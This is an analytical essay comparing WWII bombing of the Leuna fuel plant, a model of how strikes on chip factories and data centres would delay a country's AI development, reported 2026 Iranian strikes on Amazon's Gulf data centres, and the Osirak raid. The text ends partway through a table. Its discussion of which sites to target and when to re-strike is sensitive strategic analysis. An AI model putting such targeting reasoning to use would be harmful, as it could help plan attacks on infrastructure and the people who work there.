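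Workers rebuilding the fuel plants had a saying, "Today we have finished rebuilding the plants and tomorrow the bombers will come again." Leuna, the largest plant, covered 757 acres and employed about 33,000 people. After the first raid, several thousand workers had part of it running again in about ten days. Bombers returned on 28 May. Production restarted on 3 June and reached 75% of capacity by early July, but a raid on 7 July stopped it. It restarted two days later and reached 53% by 19 July, but a raid the next day shut the plant for three days. Production was back to 35% by 27 July. Raids on 28 and 29 July closed the plant again, and five more kept it closed until 14 October.

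From the first attack to the end of the war, Leuna's output averaged 9% of capacity. The Allies needed 22 attacks, 6,552 bomber flights and 18,328 tons of bombs to hold it there.

*The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical Industry* (2012), a reposted account of what survey teams found at the plants, has a log of the damage at Leuna. It includes estimates, after most of the raids, of how long recovery would take if no more bombs fell:

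| Raid | Output just before (% of normal) | Bombs that hit the plant (tons) | Estimated time to regain 70% of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 1944 | 8 | 41 | 22 days |
| 7 July | 76 | 31 | under 14 days |
| 20 July | 53 | 87 | 14 days |
| 28–29 July | 35 | 291 | 4 to 5 months |
| 24 August | 0 | 75 | 6 months |
| 14 January 1945 | 15 | 260 | 9 months |
| 4–5 April | 20 | 61 | about 10 months |

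Leuna's rebuild time rose from weeks to most of a year as bombs fell on unfinished repairs, whereas the formulas treat rebuild time as constant. The 24 August raid dropped fewer tons on the plant than the 20 July raid, but the plant needed about thirteen times as long to recover. An owner that repairs quickly between early strikes may therefore gain more than the formulas imply, because it keeps damage from accumulating.

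Treating a site as either on or off also fits Leuna badly. By the Survey's dates, the plant was producing something on about 56 of the 77 days between 12 May and 28 July, but often far below capacity. The formula for gradual recovery, G/(2R), fits better. The 22 attacks came about 16 days apart on average (G), and after the raid of 28 May full recovery was estimated to take 84 days (R). This gives an average output of about 9%, which matches the actual figure. The match is partly luck, because the true recovery time grew much longer than 84 days, which should have lowered output, while several autumn raids missed the plant almost completely, which should have raised it.

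### How the Allies timed their raids

*BDA* (Ehlers 2005), a history of how the Allies assessed bomb damage, describes how they tracked repairs so they could time further raids. Reconnaissance aircraft photographed each plant after an attack and went back later to look for repairs. Specialists estimated when production would resume, and a joint committee used their estimates to issue a weekly list of priority targets. The Allies also checked the photographs against decrypted German messages.

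Allied estimates of repair time were often wrong. After the first raid on Leuna, British analysts expected the plant to stay shut for at least a month and to run at half capacity for the month after that. It was producing again within about ten days. Analysts working from photographs could identify a wrecked boiler house more easily than they could judge how fast the Germans would repair it. According to Ehlers, the Germans often restarted plants well before the Allies expected, but the next raid usually came just before or shortly after the restart.

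The sources appear to disagree about whether Leuna was running in August. In a report to Hitler on 30 August, transcribed in the forum thread *Strategic Bombing Campaign Impact on German Oil Production*, the armaments minister Albert Speer counted Leuna among three plants that had only recently restarted when bombers stopped them again. The Survey lists Leuna as closed throughout that month. Perhaps a small part of the plant had restarted, but made too little for the Survey to count as production.

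In late August the committee advised commanders to attack important plants again without waiting for proof that they had restarted, which was an attempt to push D in the formulas to zero. Good photographs soon became scarce because autumn cloud hid the plants from cameras as well as bombers. In mid-October the Allies were unsure about the condition of eight synthetic plants. In September, total German oil output was 23.5% of its earlier level, and it rose to 32% in October.

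In November the two officers who chaired the committee's successor instead proposed heavier attacks on the biggest plants, including ones that were not yet working, to keep them shut for longer. That meant raising R rather than lowering D. An attacker that can't see the site for weeks at a time gains more from damage that takes months to repair than from perfect timing.

### What the repair programme achieved

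Hitler put Edmund Geilenberg in charge of repairs on 30 May 1944, with authority to take men and materials from other war industries. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey reports that as many as 350,000 men worked for him, while Ehlers gives 300,000 and notes that they included slave labourers. Speer also asked the police, the labour service and the customs guard for their electricians, pipe-layers and welders.

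After the war, Speer said that these efforts usually gave a plant the equivalent of 10 to 14 days' normal output before the next raids. Speed had some value, because with slower repairs many plants would have made no fuel at all, and the Allies could have sent some of their bombers elsewhere. But the plants still made far too little fuel. Output from the synthetic plants fell from 316,000 tons a month before the attacks to 17,000 in September. Early in 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks to hold the Russians at the Vistula, but the tanks ran out of fuel there.

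Some of Geilenberg's workers were building underground plants, which would have been much harder to bomb, but the war ended before they finished. According to Speer, General Ludendorff had wanted Leuna underground when it was built in 1916, but the chemical industry ignored such advice. A safer site that takes longer to build is of little use to an owner who starts work on it only after the bombing has begun, unless the owner has another source of supply in the meantime.

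Germany's ball-bearing industry recovered under a similar repair effort, and the main difference was that the attacker paused. About half of German output came from plants around Schweinfurt. After an American raid in August 1943, production there fell to 35% of its earlier level. In a second raid, in October, the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers, and they did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months. The Germans appointed an official with unlimited priority for men and materials, moved some of the production elsewhere, redesigned equipment to use other bearings and drew on their stocks. By autumn 1944 output was back to its pre-raid level, despite further attacks.

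The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the ball-bearing raids had any measurable effect on essential war production. Fast repair was only part of the reason. Ball-bearing production was easier to disperse than fuel production, and the machine tools had survived much better than the buildings around them. But the four months without attacks gave the Germans time to repair and disperse, and the fuel plants had no such pause in the summer of 1944.

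### How a fuel plant differs from an AI cluster

Most of the damage at Leuna was to pipes, cables and sewers. A single raid could break them in hundreds of places and stop the whole plant, but workers could mend them with materials on hand. The plant also had many copies of its main equipment, including 65 gas generators, so it could lose several and still restart. *The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical Industry* concludes that the bombing stopped production mainly by using up labour, and that destroying heavy compressors and generators would have stopped it for longer.

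An attack on a cluster's substation or chillers would resemble the raids on Leuna, and a large repair crew with spare parts could considerably shorten the rebuild. Burnt accelerators are more like the heavy compressors, because extra electricians can't repair them. The raid of 7 July did 5.9 million Reichsmarks of damage, when a typical hydrogenation plant (the kind that made fuel from coal) cost about 100 million. Germany could afford to repair damage like that many times, but a cluster's owner might lose most of the site's value in a single strike.

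Only about a tenth of the bombs dropped on Leuna landed inside the plant. Modern missiles and drones are far more accurate, so a successful strike would take much less effort. But the Allies were already fighting a total war and had little to fear from one more raid. A government that bombs a cluster in peacetime risks retaliation each time, so it may strike less often than its weapons would allow.

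The largest difference is that Germany's army needed more fuel every day, while an AI developer may need only one completed run. At Leuna's average of 9% of capacity, a four-month run with saved states would take about 44 months, probably too long to matter in a race. But if the first strike came three weeks before the end of the run, the remaining work would take about eight months at that rate, and bombing the cluster after that wouldn't destroy the model.

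## How much one strike and continuing strikes would delay AI development

To hold back a country with dozens of large clusters, an attacker has to destroy a large share of the national compute and then prevent its replacement. No state has tried this, so estimates of the delay have to come from models. The essay *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* describes one and uses it to estimate a delay of roughly one to five years.

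### How the model works

The model measures progress in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a new training method reaches the same capability with half the computation, the same chips supply twice as much effective compute.

The calculation has four steps:

1. The modeller sets a target, such as the effective compute needed for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, or for superintelligence. The milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.
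2. A forecast gives the compute that the United States and China will have over time. Global growth comes from Romeo Dean, the chip specialist on the team behind the scenario AI 2027, and the national shares come mostly from Epoch AI's data. China starts with about 14% of the world's AI compute. The author cuts this to 9% by the date of the strike, expecting limits on chip imports, smuggling and remote access.
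3. The AI Futures Project's model of software progress estimates how fast algorithms improve with that much compute.
4. The modeller removes the compute that the strike destroys and runs the forecast again. The delay is the gap between the dates at which the two timelines reach the target.

A strike leaves the country with fewer chips to train on. Because of the third step, it also slows software progress, since researchers have fewer chips for testing ideas. The model also assumes that the country responds by racing and spends whatever it takes to keep construction on the original schedule.

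### Why a single strike washes out

One of the smallest attacks in the model destroys 50 to 90% of a country's compute once and leaves the chip factories intact. The attacker would have to hit roughly a few dozen sites, but the country would reach its target only slightly later. The delay is small because most of the compute the country will be using in a few years hasn't been built yet.

Suppose a country's compute grows by a factor of g each year, and a strike destroys a fraction f of it. If construction continues on schedule, then after t years the country has gᵗ − f times its pre-strike compute, instead of gᵗ times. In years, it is behind schedule by

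−ln(1 − f/gᵗ) ÷ ln g

A growth factor of 3 per year is a reasonable illustration, since Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling annually and Anthropic's quadrupling. If a country's compute triples each year and a strike destroys 90% of it, the country is at first 25 months behind. Seven months later, it has as much compute as before the strike. After a year, it has 2.1 times the pre-strike amount instead of the planned 3 times, which puts it four months behind. After two years, it is about one month behind.

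The delay lasts longer when compute grows more slowly. If compute only doubles each year, the country is still ten months behind after one year and four months behind after two.

### Attacking the chip supply

An attacker can cut the supply of new compute by hitting chip factories. Fewer than about ten plants make and package nearly all frontier AI chips, and the essay estimates that losing them would remove more than 90% of new compute for years. In the model, the longest delay from this attack is nearly ten times the longest from hitting data centres alone.

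A war could also delay AI development, even if no one targeted AI. Most advanced AI chips come from TSMC in Taiwan. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites a warning by TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, that its factories would stop working if China invaded.

But attacking factories works best early, when few people have seen evidence of dangerous AI. By the time such evidence appears, the country has already installed most of the chips it needs. The model's next scenario therefore combines attacks on factories with attacks on installed chips. Combining them hardly increases the longest delay, but attacks later in AI development remain effective, because a country that has lost its installed chips depends on new ones again.

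In the largest scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of the country's compute, and then 90% of the new compute that comes online each month. With the factories destroyed as well, about a tenth of the planned chips get made and about a tenth of those survive.

A simplified version of these scenarios shows how far the country's hardware falls behind. It assumes that compute would otherwise triple each year and that the factories stay out of action for three years, and it ignores software, so its results are not the essay's own.

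| What the attacker destroys | Months behind at once | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of installed compute, once | 25 | 4 | 1 | under 1 |
| 90% of chip production | 0 | 10 | 18 | 22 |
| Both | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Both, then 90% of new compute each month | 25 | 35 | 43 | 47 |

If strikes destroy 90% of new compute each month but the factories keep working, the figures are the same as in the third row. The country always has a tenth of the compute it planned, so it stays 25 months behind. Even with the attacks continuing, it passes its pre-strike level of compute after 25 months.

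Each further tenfold cut in compute adds another 25 months of delay. Going from 90% destruction to 99% therefore delays the country as much as the first 90% did, so an attacker gains a lot by hitting the last few sites. For comparison, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses the rule of thumb that ten times as much compute gives a lead of one to two years.

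In the essay's full model, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years, even if the strikes continue. The upper end of the one-to-five-year range presumably applies to earlier attacks. The three-year limit depends heavily on assuming that AI will by then be speeding up AI research, so that better algorithms soon make up for missing chips. If that effect is weak, late strikes would cause longer delays.

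How much a strike would delay AI development also depends on how soon superintelligence would otherwise arrive. The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts earlier since publishing its model. Within three months, one of its forecasters moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group has since shortened its forecasts again. If superintelligence is that close, much of the necessary compute may already be running, and an attack on chip factories would come too late to cause much delay.

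### Concentrating the surviving compute

After a strike, a government could take over the surviving chips and give them to its leading AI project. In the essay's scenario, the project receives 90% of these chips and 90% of all later additions, and uses them all for research and training. If the takeover happens in the same month as the combined attack on data centres and factories, it almost cancels the delay.

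This works because even the leading company normally has only part of a country's compute and uses some of that to serve customers. In the model, the customers' share starts at 37% of the company's compute and falls to about 9%. Suppose the leading company holds a quarter of the national total (an invented figure) and uses 37% of its compute to serve customers. Its research then gets about 16% of the country's compute. If a strike destroys half of the national total and the government concentrates the rest, the project gets 45% of the original total, nearly three times as much as before. The project ends up with less than it started with only if the attacker destroys more than about 82% of the country's compute. If the attacker destroys 90%, the project has 57% of its earlier research compute.

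A weak attack could therefore speed up the project it was meant to stop. In the author's example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan alarms the US government into pooling American compute, which gives the leading company more compute than it would otherwise have had.

The real gain would probably be smaller, because chips taken from several companies sit at different sites and would help more with separate experiments than with one large training run. A country can also concentrate its chips before any attack, which leaves less to gain from doing so afterward. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 GPUs or more so that at least one Chinese developer can keep up with American ones. If it does, China would have fewer other chips to gather after a strike, and the attacker would have larger targets.

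### How much lost compute needs replacing

If software keeps improving, the country doesn't have to replace everything it lost. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combined many tests of AI ability into a single scale and compared models' scores with the compute used to train them. According to Epoch AI's summary, the paper found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, after about 15 months the surviving tenth of a country's chips could train any model that the whole stock could have trained on the day of the attack.

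Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. Earlier work covering 2012 to 2023 found a factor of about 3 per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 per year, based on how quickly later models match a known capability with less compute. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objects that most of that result comes from a few unusually wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, because almost any later model looks efficient beside them. The lower figures seem safer for a country planning how to finish a project after a strike.

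Anthropic's recent disclosures also suggest that a frontier training run needs less compute than outsiders thought. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress has contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Since this covers only most of the models, the largest may have used more, as a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out.

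If an Nvidia H100 GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its peak, 100,000 of them can do 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Even 10,000 could do it in under ten months. An attacker that destroys 90% of American compute might therefore leave more than enough for a training run of this size.

Inventing the better algorithms takes compute as well, though. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and his colleague Sam McCandlish likewise called it an important basis for AI development, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

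(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If research compute falls to a tenth and the labour stays the same, software progress slows to 0.1^0.45, or 35%, of its former speed. This changes the time the surviving tenth needs to match the pre-strike stock:

| Normal yearly gain in software efficiency | Months needed at normal speed | Months needed at 35% speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 | 71 |
| 6 times | 15 | 43 |
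| 16 times | 10 | 28 |
| 60 times | 7 | 19 |

At a sixfold yearly gain, the wait grows from 15 months to about three and a half years, so replacement chips matter a lot. But the country could also use advances published elsewhere, which would bring its wait closer to the figures in the first column. Concentration would also shorten the wait, by restoring the leading project's compute for experiments.

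Some improvements survive a strike better than others. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. A developer can store copies of a good dataset far from the cluster, as it can with weights. However, the experiments were very small, and *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many algorithmic improvements help less at small scales. A country that has lost most of its chips may therefore lose part of the benefit of methods designed for larger runs.

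### Money and staff

Private investors might stop paying for new data centres long before the chips ran out. The essay accepts this and supposes that the government would make up the difference. If the attacker destroys 90% of new compute each month, the country pays for ten accelerators to keep one. You's figures put Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $40 billion a year. At that rate of loss, the same spending would leave it with the compute that $4 billion buys now. Even without strikes, a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

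Concentrating chips on research makes the shortage of money worse, because a project that stops serving customers loses the revenue that was paying for new chips. The government would probably have to fund both the research and the rebuilding. If it didn't, and construction stopped after a 90% loss, the country would fall another year behind its hardware schedule every year.

The model includes only attacks on compute and assumes that researchers are unharmed. That is plausible for missile strikes on remote data centres but less so for a wider war. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* argues that losing the thousands of AI experts around San Francisco and London to death, the draft or evacuation would plausibly set progress back by years. As AI systems take over more of the research, some of the labour in Tadepalli's formula also depends on the accelerators under attack. If all of the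 labour did, a 90% loss of compute would slow software progress to 10% of its normal speed instead of 35%.

### Finding and hitting every new site

An attacker can't destroy 90% of new compute each month unless it can find at least that much. If it finds 80% of the country's compute, old and new, and destroys 90% of what it finds, 28% survives. With compute tripling each year and the factories intact, that puts the country 14 months behind, instead of the 25 months that losing 90% would cause. If the attacker finds only 46%, the share of world capacity in Epoch AI's public database, the country is 6 months behind. A government would probably find more than that, but the country under attack would have a strong reason to hide new sites.

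The attacker also has to keep succeeding. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that repeated sabotage stops being viable because each side strengthens its defences and uses up its sabotage methods. Suppose the attacker destroys 90% of new compute in the first year but only 50% after that, because the country has improved its air defences. The country's hardware would be 25 months behind at the end of the first year and 11 months behind at the end of the second.

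## Amazon's data centres in the Gulf: struck, under repair and struck again

Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain provide the longest record so far of an owner trying to restore computing sites during a war. They are commercial cloud sites, where Amazon rents computers to other organisations. Iran hit them as part of a wider war with the United States and Israel, not to hold back AI development, so its reasons for striking again differ from those of a government that fears a rival's AI. But fire, water and loss of power would damage an AI cluster in similar ways, and its owner would face the same choice between repairing quickly and moving the work elsewhere.

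### The strikes of 1 and 2 March

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, and each of its two Gulf regions has three "availability zones". A zone is one or more data centres with their own power supply, far enough from the other zones that a single fire or power cut shouldn't affect more than one.

The war began on 28 February 2026, and Iranian drones reached the data centres the next day. According to the public incident log of Amazon's cloud business (AWS, 2026), objects hit a data centre in one UAE zone on the afternoon of 1 March and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power to the building and its generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to switch it back on. The next morning, about 17 hours after the strike, Amazon began investigating failures in a second UAE zone and in a Bahrain zone within about three minutes of each other. It then confirmed that drones had hit two of its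 UAE facilities directly and that another had damaged a Bahrain facility by striking nearby.

The strikes damaged the buildings' structure and cut off power, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Amazon listed cooling and power systems among the repairs needed, but it hasn't published how many servers it lost.

Amazon's estimates of the recovery time kept growing. On the first day it expected recovery to take several hours, on the second at least a day, and on 30 April several months. In September it gave no date. The owner of a struck AI cluster would probably also underestimate the recovery time at first, because engineers can't test the equipment in a burnt building until it is safe to go in.

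### The loss of a second zone in Bahrain

The software company Elastic, which runs services on Amazon's cloud, told customers by 24 March that it had found a further potential disruption in Bahrain, according to its *Connectivity disruption for AWS Bahrain (me-south-1)* (2026). Amazon's later summary of the outage doesn't list a separate loss at that time. The cause may have been more trouble in the already damaged zone, or a disruption elsewhere that Amazon fixed.

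On 31 March Iran threatened American technology companies operating in the Middle East. The next day, an Iranian strike started a fire at a company's premises in Bahrain. The interior ministry confirmed the attack and the fire without naming the company, but an unnamed source told the Financial Times that Amazon's cloud operations had been damaged (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Amazon did not respond to requests for comment (MEA Tech Watch, 2026, *AWS Bahrain facility struck for second time*). IBTimes India identified the site as the headquarters of Batelco, Bahrain's largest telecommunications company, which hosts equipment linked to Amazon.

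On 30 April Amazon announced that the whole Bahrain region was unavailable, that the UAE region couldn't reliably support customers, and that it had suspended billing in both. News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) had earlier reported only a temporary disruption to services. In September Amazon explained that Bahrain had gone down after the loss of a second zone in April. The strike on 1 April is the likely cause, though Amazon didn't give a day or mention Batelco in its notice.

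### The claim of 21 July

Fighting between the United States and Iran resumed in July after a ceasefire broke down. On 21 July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify the claim (*Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, reposted by SeekAndFind, 2026), and neither could Reuters. The News noted that Bahrain had not officially confirmed it. Bahrain's military said the same day that it had intercepted Iranian attacks (The New Arab, *Iran hits Bahrain, Kuwait, and Jordan*), so it may have stopped some or all of the missiles.

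Two months later, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported the cruise-missile strike as a fact but the destruction as a claim. Amazon's September account of how it lost the region covers the damage in March and April but does not mention July. The omission could mean that the missiles missed, air defences stopped them, or they hit buildings that were already out of use.

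| Date in 2026 | Reported event | State of the Bahrain region beforehand | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Drones hit two UAE facilities and damage one in Bahrain | Working normally | Amazon |
| By 24 March | Further disruption in Bahrain | One zone damaged | A customer of Amazon's cloud |
| 1 April | Strike and fire at a company's premises in Bahrain | One zone damaged | The interior ministry, but not that the site was Amazon's |
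| April | Loss of a second Bahrain zone | One zone damaged | Amazon, in September |
| 21 July | Cruise missiles "destroy" Amazon's main Bahrain site | Entirely offline | Nobody outside Iran |

### Why the backup zones failed together

Amazon designed its main storage service to keep working if it lost any one zone. It did so after the first UAE strike, but after the second, many attempts to read or save data failed. For a time, customers also couldn't start new machines anywhere in the region, even in the zone that still had power. Many of Amazon's other services depend on that storage service and on one database service, so the problems spread to parts of the system that the drones hadn't hit.

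Zones protect customers well against accidents, because accidents rarely happen in two places at once. If each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in any month, independently of the others, at least two will fail in the same month about once in 280 years. If the chance of losing at least one zone stays the same, but the cause is an attacker who hits a second zone half the time, the region loses two zones about once in six years. An attacker who knows how a cloud region works can make that more likely by deliberately targeting two zones, though no public evidence shows that Iran planned its strikes that way.

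The order of events in Bahrain also gives a reason to repair quickly. Thirty days passed between the first damage there and the strike of 1 April. If Amazon had restored the first zone within that time, losing another would have left two zones working, and the storage service could have carried on. If strikes hit the remaining zones at random at rate λ, and R is the first zone's repair time, the chance of losing a second zone before the repair is finished is

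1 − e^(−λR)

At an average of one strike a month, the chance of another strike before repairs are finished is 39% for a two-week repair and over 99% for a six-month one. So fast repair is most valuable while the owner still has just enough capacity to keep the whole system running.

A training cluster spread over neighbouring buildings has less protection than a cloud region, because losing one building interrupts the training run until engineers restart it on the remaining machines.

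### What data Amazon could not recover

On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore access to anything stored only in the Bahrain region, or only in the first UAE zone to be hit. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) described the losses as permanent. Unlike Yandex, Amazon hasn't published how much data it lost.

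Some reports claimed more than Amazon had announced. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026), for example, reported that several sites could not restart. Amazon's wording covers only the data and the customers' systems on the old machines, and the company said it was replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE. For Bahrain, it promised only long-term customer support and another update in early 2027.

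Most customers in Bahrain escaped the loss because they had about a month's warning. Amazon began advising them to leave after the first zone was damaged, and most had moved before the second failed. Those who stayed had few options afterwards. *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a status page from the database company MongoDB, warned in early September that its customers' systems in Bahrain couldn't be run, changed, moved or backed up.

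The owner of a training run would need much less warning, because sending a ten-terabyte checkpoint over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes a little over two hours and no live service has to keep running during the move. The copy also has to go far enough away. A checkpoint in another zone of the same region would have survived an ordinary fire, but in Bahrain it could have been lost along with the original.

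### Whether repair drew the later attacks

Amazon began trying to restore power to the first Bahrain zone the day it failed, before the later attacks. But a different zone failed in April. If the strike of 1 April caused that failure, Iran hit a site that was still working, as an attacker would if it wanted to disrupt Amazon's services and paid no attention to the repairs.

Amazon was also repairing its UAE sites, and it reported no further strikes there in its notices. The comparison with Bahrain is weak, because it involves only two countries and Amazon moved most of its updates from the public log to private messages on 3 March. Bahrain was also under much wider attack, and Iran struck it every day for nearly two weeks in July.

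Iran's stated reasons for its attacks changed over time, and none concerned repair. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Revolutionary Guards said they had struck in March because Amazon supported the American military. This has some basis, since Amazon's cloud does carry American military work. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for putting commercial data centres in the Gulf to military use.

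The company's nationality seems to have mattered more in April. The threat issued the day before the attack named 18 firms, including Apple, Tesla and Nvidia. MEA Tech Watch's *Iran strikes Batelco headquarters in Bahrain* called the attack an escalation from the March strikes, which Iran had presented mainly as responses to American military operations. Iran still cited military and intelligence work too.

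Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet, quotes the Guards as saying that the July attack was retaliation for American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant. By then the Bahrain region had been offline for more than two months, as Amazon had announced on a public web page, so bombing it could no longer interrupt any support for American forces. But a state can retaliate against a site that isn't working, as long as it is valuable, American and within range. A site with no customers also has an advantage for the attacker, because nobody can tell from a new outage, or the lack of one, whether the missiles hit.

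Iran could still have meant to stop Amazon from reopening. Amazon wrote on 30 April that it was restoring normal operations, so Iranian planners had grounds to expect a restart. It is uncertain whether they could see any work at the Bahrain sites in July. In September Amazon said it had assessed the equipment and tried every way of recovering the data, which engineers can do without rebuilding anything. But at about the same time the Wall Street Journal wrote that the company was repairing the sites, according to a repost of the article's opening, *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (BenLurkin, 2026). Satellite images from June and July could help settle the question if they showed new chillers or construction crews.

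The timing of the attacks fits the course of the war better than the timing of the repairs. The March attacks came at the start of the fighting, the April strike came a day after a public threat, and the July claim came about ten days after hostilities resumed. So repair probably did not cause the April attack, and there is little reason to think it caused the one claimed in July. This is only mildly reassuring for the owner of an AI cluster, whose attacker may care much more about repairs than Iran apparently did.

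### Moving the customers and giving no date

On 2 March, Amazon began urging customers of its Gulf data centres to move their work to the United States, Europe or Asia, because the conflict made conditions in the region unpredictable. Its engineers prioritised the tools that customers needed to copy their data out. They also changed the storage software so that it could run with fewer zones, which restored some services before the buildings were repaired.

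This choice cost Amazon relatively little, because a customer that moves from Bahrain to Frankfurt still pays Amazon. The cloud business took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Haranas. A working month in Bahrain was probably worth less to Amazon than the expected cost of losing the equipment again, so by the earlier formula it was better to wait.

Amazon hasn't explained why it gives no restart date. After three estimates that proved too short, it may not know. A date would also have encouraged customers to stay, and those who stayed in Bahrain after the first strike risked losing their data. Iran, too, would have known when the site would next be worth attacking.

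Both regions were still listed as major outages on 18 November, more than eight months after the first strike, according to Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, a page that tracks the company's status feed. Attacks on Bahrain had just picked up again. The country had its first nationwide alert in months on 15 November (Vujanovic, 2026, *Bahrain intercepts Iranian attacks after first nationwide alert in months*), and an Iranian attack hit an industrial facility a week later (CNA, 2026, *Bahrain says Iranian attack hits industrial facility as air defences intercept attacks*). If Amazon had hurried to install new servers by then, they would have been exposed to the renewed fighting.

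The eight months are therefore a poor guide to how fast an AI cluster could return. Amazon was repairing in a war zone with little reason to hurry, while a government racing to finish a training run might accept far more cost and danger. That government would also find it harder to copy Amazon's solution of moving customers one at a time into spare capacity around the world, because a large training run has to move as a whole.

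### Investment and insurance

The attacks have complicated the UAE's plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi, which Emirati leaders unveiled during President Trump's visit in May 2025. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant and eventually to take one gigawatt, or 20% of the capacity. By mid-September 2026 it still hadn't signed a lease, people familiar with the matter told the Journal, which described the deal as apparently stalled. OpenAI did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment, and the war may not be the only reason for the delay.

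*The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) notes that Iran had also named the campus as a target. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was rethinking how and where to build it, and underground halls are among the ideas (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Investors haven't given up on the Gulf, however. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), an analysis from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, reports that Silicon Valley is looking at moving some of its computing abroad and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE are competing for it.

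Ordinary commercial property insurance usually excludes war damage, so an owner who rebuilds in a war zone has to buy separate cover, persuade a government to provide it, or carry the risk of further losses itself. In its public notices, Amazon does not give the cost of the Gulf damage or indicate whether insurers will pay for any of it.

The price of such cover depends mainly on how likely another strike is. Epoch AI puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. If the site had a 10% chance of total destruction each year, an insurer would have to charge $3.8 billion a year to break even. Owning the site's servers and network already costs about $6.2 billion a year, so the insurance would add roughly 60% to that. If a strike would destroy only the buildings, power and cooling, the break-even premium would fall to $1.2 billion a year. Protecting the accelerators from fire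 and water would therefore cut both the premium and the rebuild time.

Borrowing becomes expensive for the same reason. If a lender can earn 5% safely elsewhere and would lose everything if the site burned, a 10% chance of destruction means it has to charge about 16.7% on a one-year loan to earn the same return on average. At a 2% chance, it would have to charge about 7.1%. The first strike raises the price of insurance and loans just when the owner needs to borrow for rebuilding, because insurers and lenders have learned that the site is a target.

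A very large company can avoid much of this by paying for the work itself. Haranas reports that Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, enough for almost six one-gigawatt AI data centres at the price Epoch AI gives. Unlike a developer that has borrowed against a single campus, Amazon could afford to rebuild in the Gulf without insurance or loans, and to lose the new sites as well.

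## Iraq after the Osirak strike: a hidden programme in place of the reactor

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had no spare site, whereas Amazon could move its customers' workloads to other continents after the Gulf strikes. Iraq tried to replace the reactor and failed. By the end of the decade, thousands of people were working in secret on a different way to make material for a bomb, and outsiders learned how large the effort was only after the 1991 Gulf War. Supporters of preventive strikes cite the raid as a success, while opponents argue that it drove a weapons programme into hiding.

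### What the reactor could have done

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms when uranium absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from its natural 0.7% to around 90%. Osirak gave Iraq some chance of obtaining both materials, because its fuel was 93% uranium-235 and its operators could have put extra uranium in or around the core to make plutonium.

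But it was not the reactor Iraq had wanted. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), reports that Iraq first asked for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead agreed in 1975 to sell it a research reactor of a type that makes plutonium inefficiently. Estimates of how much it could have made vary tenfold:

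| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, with uranium only in spare positions in the core | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
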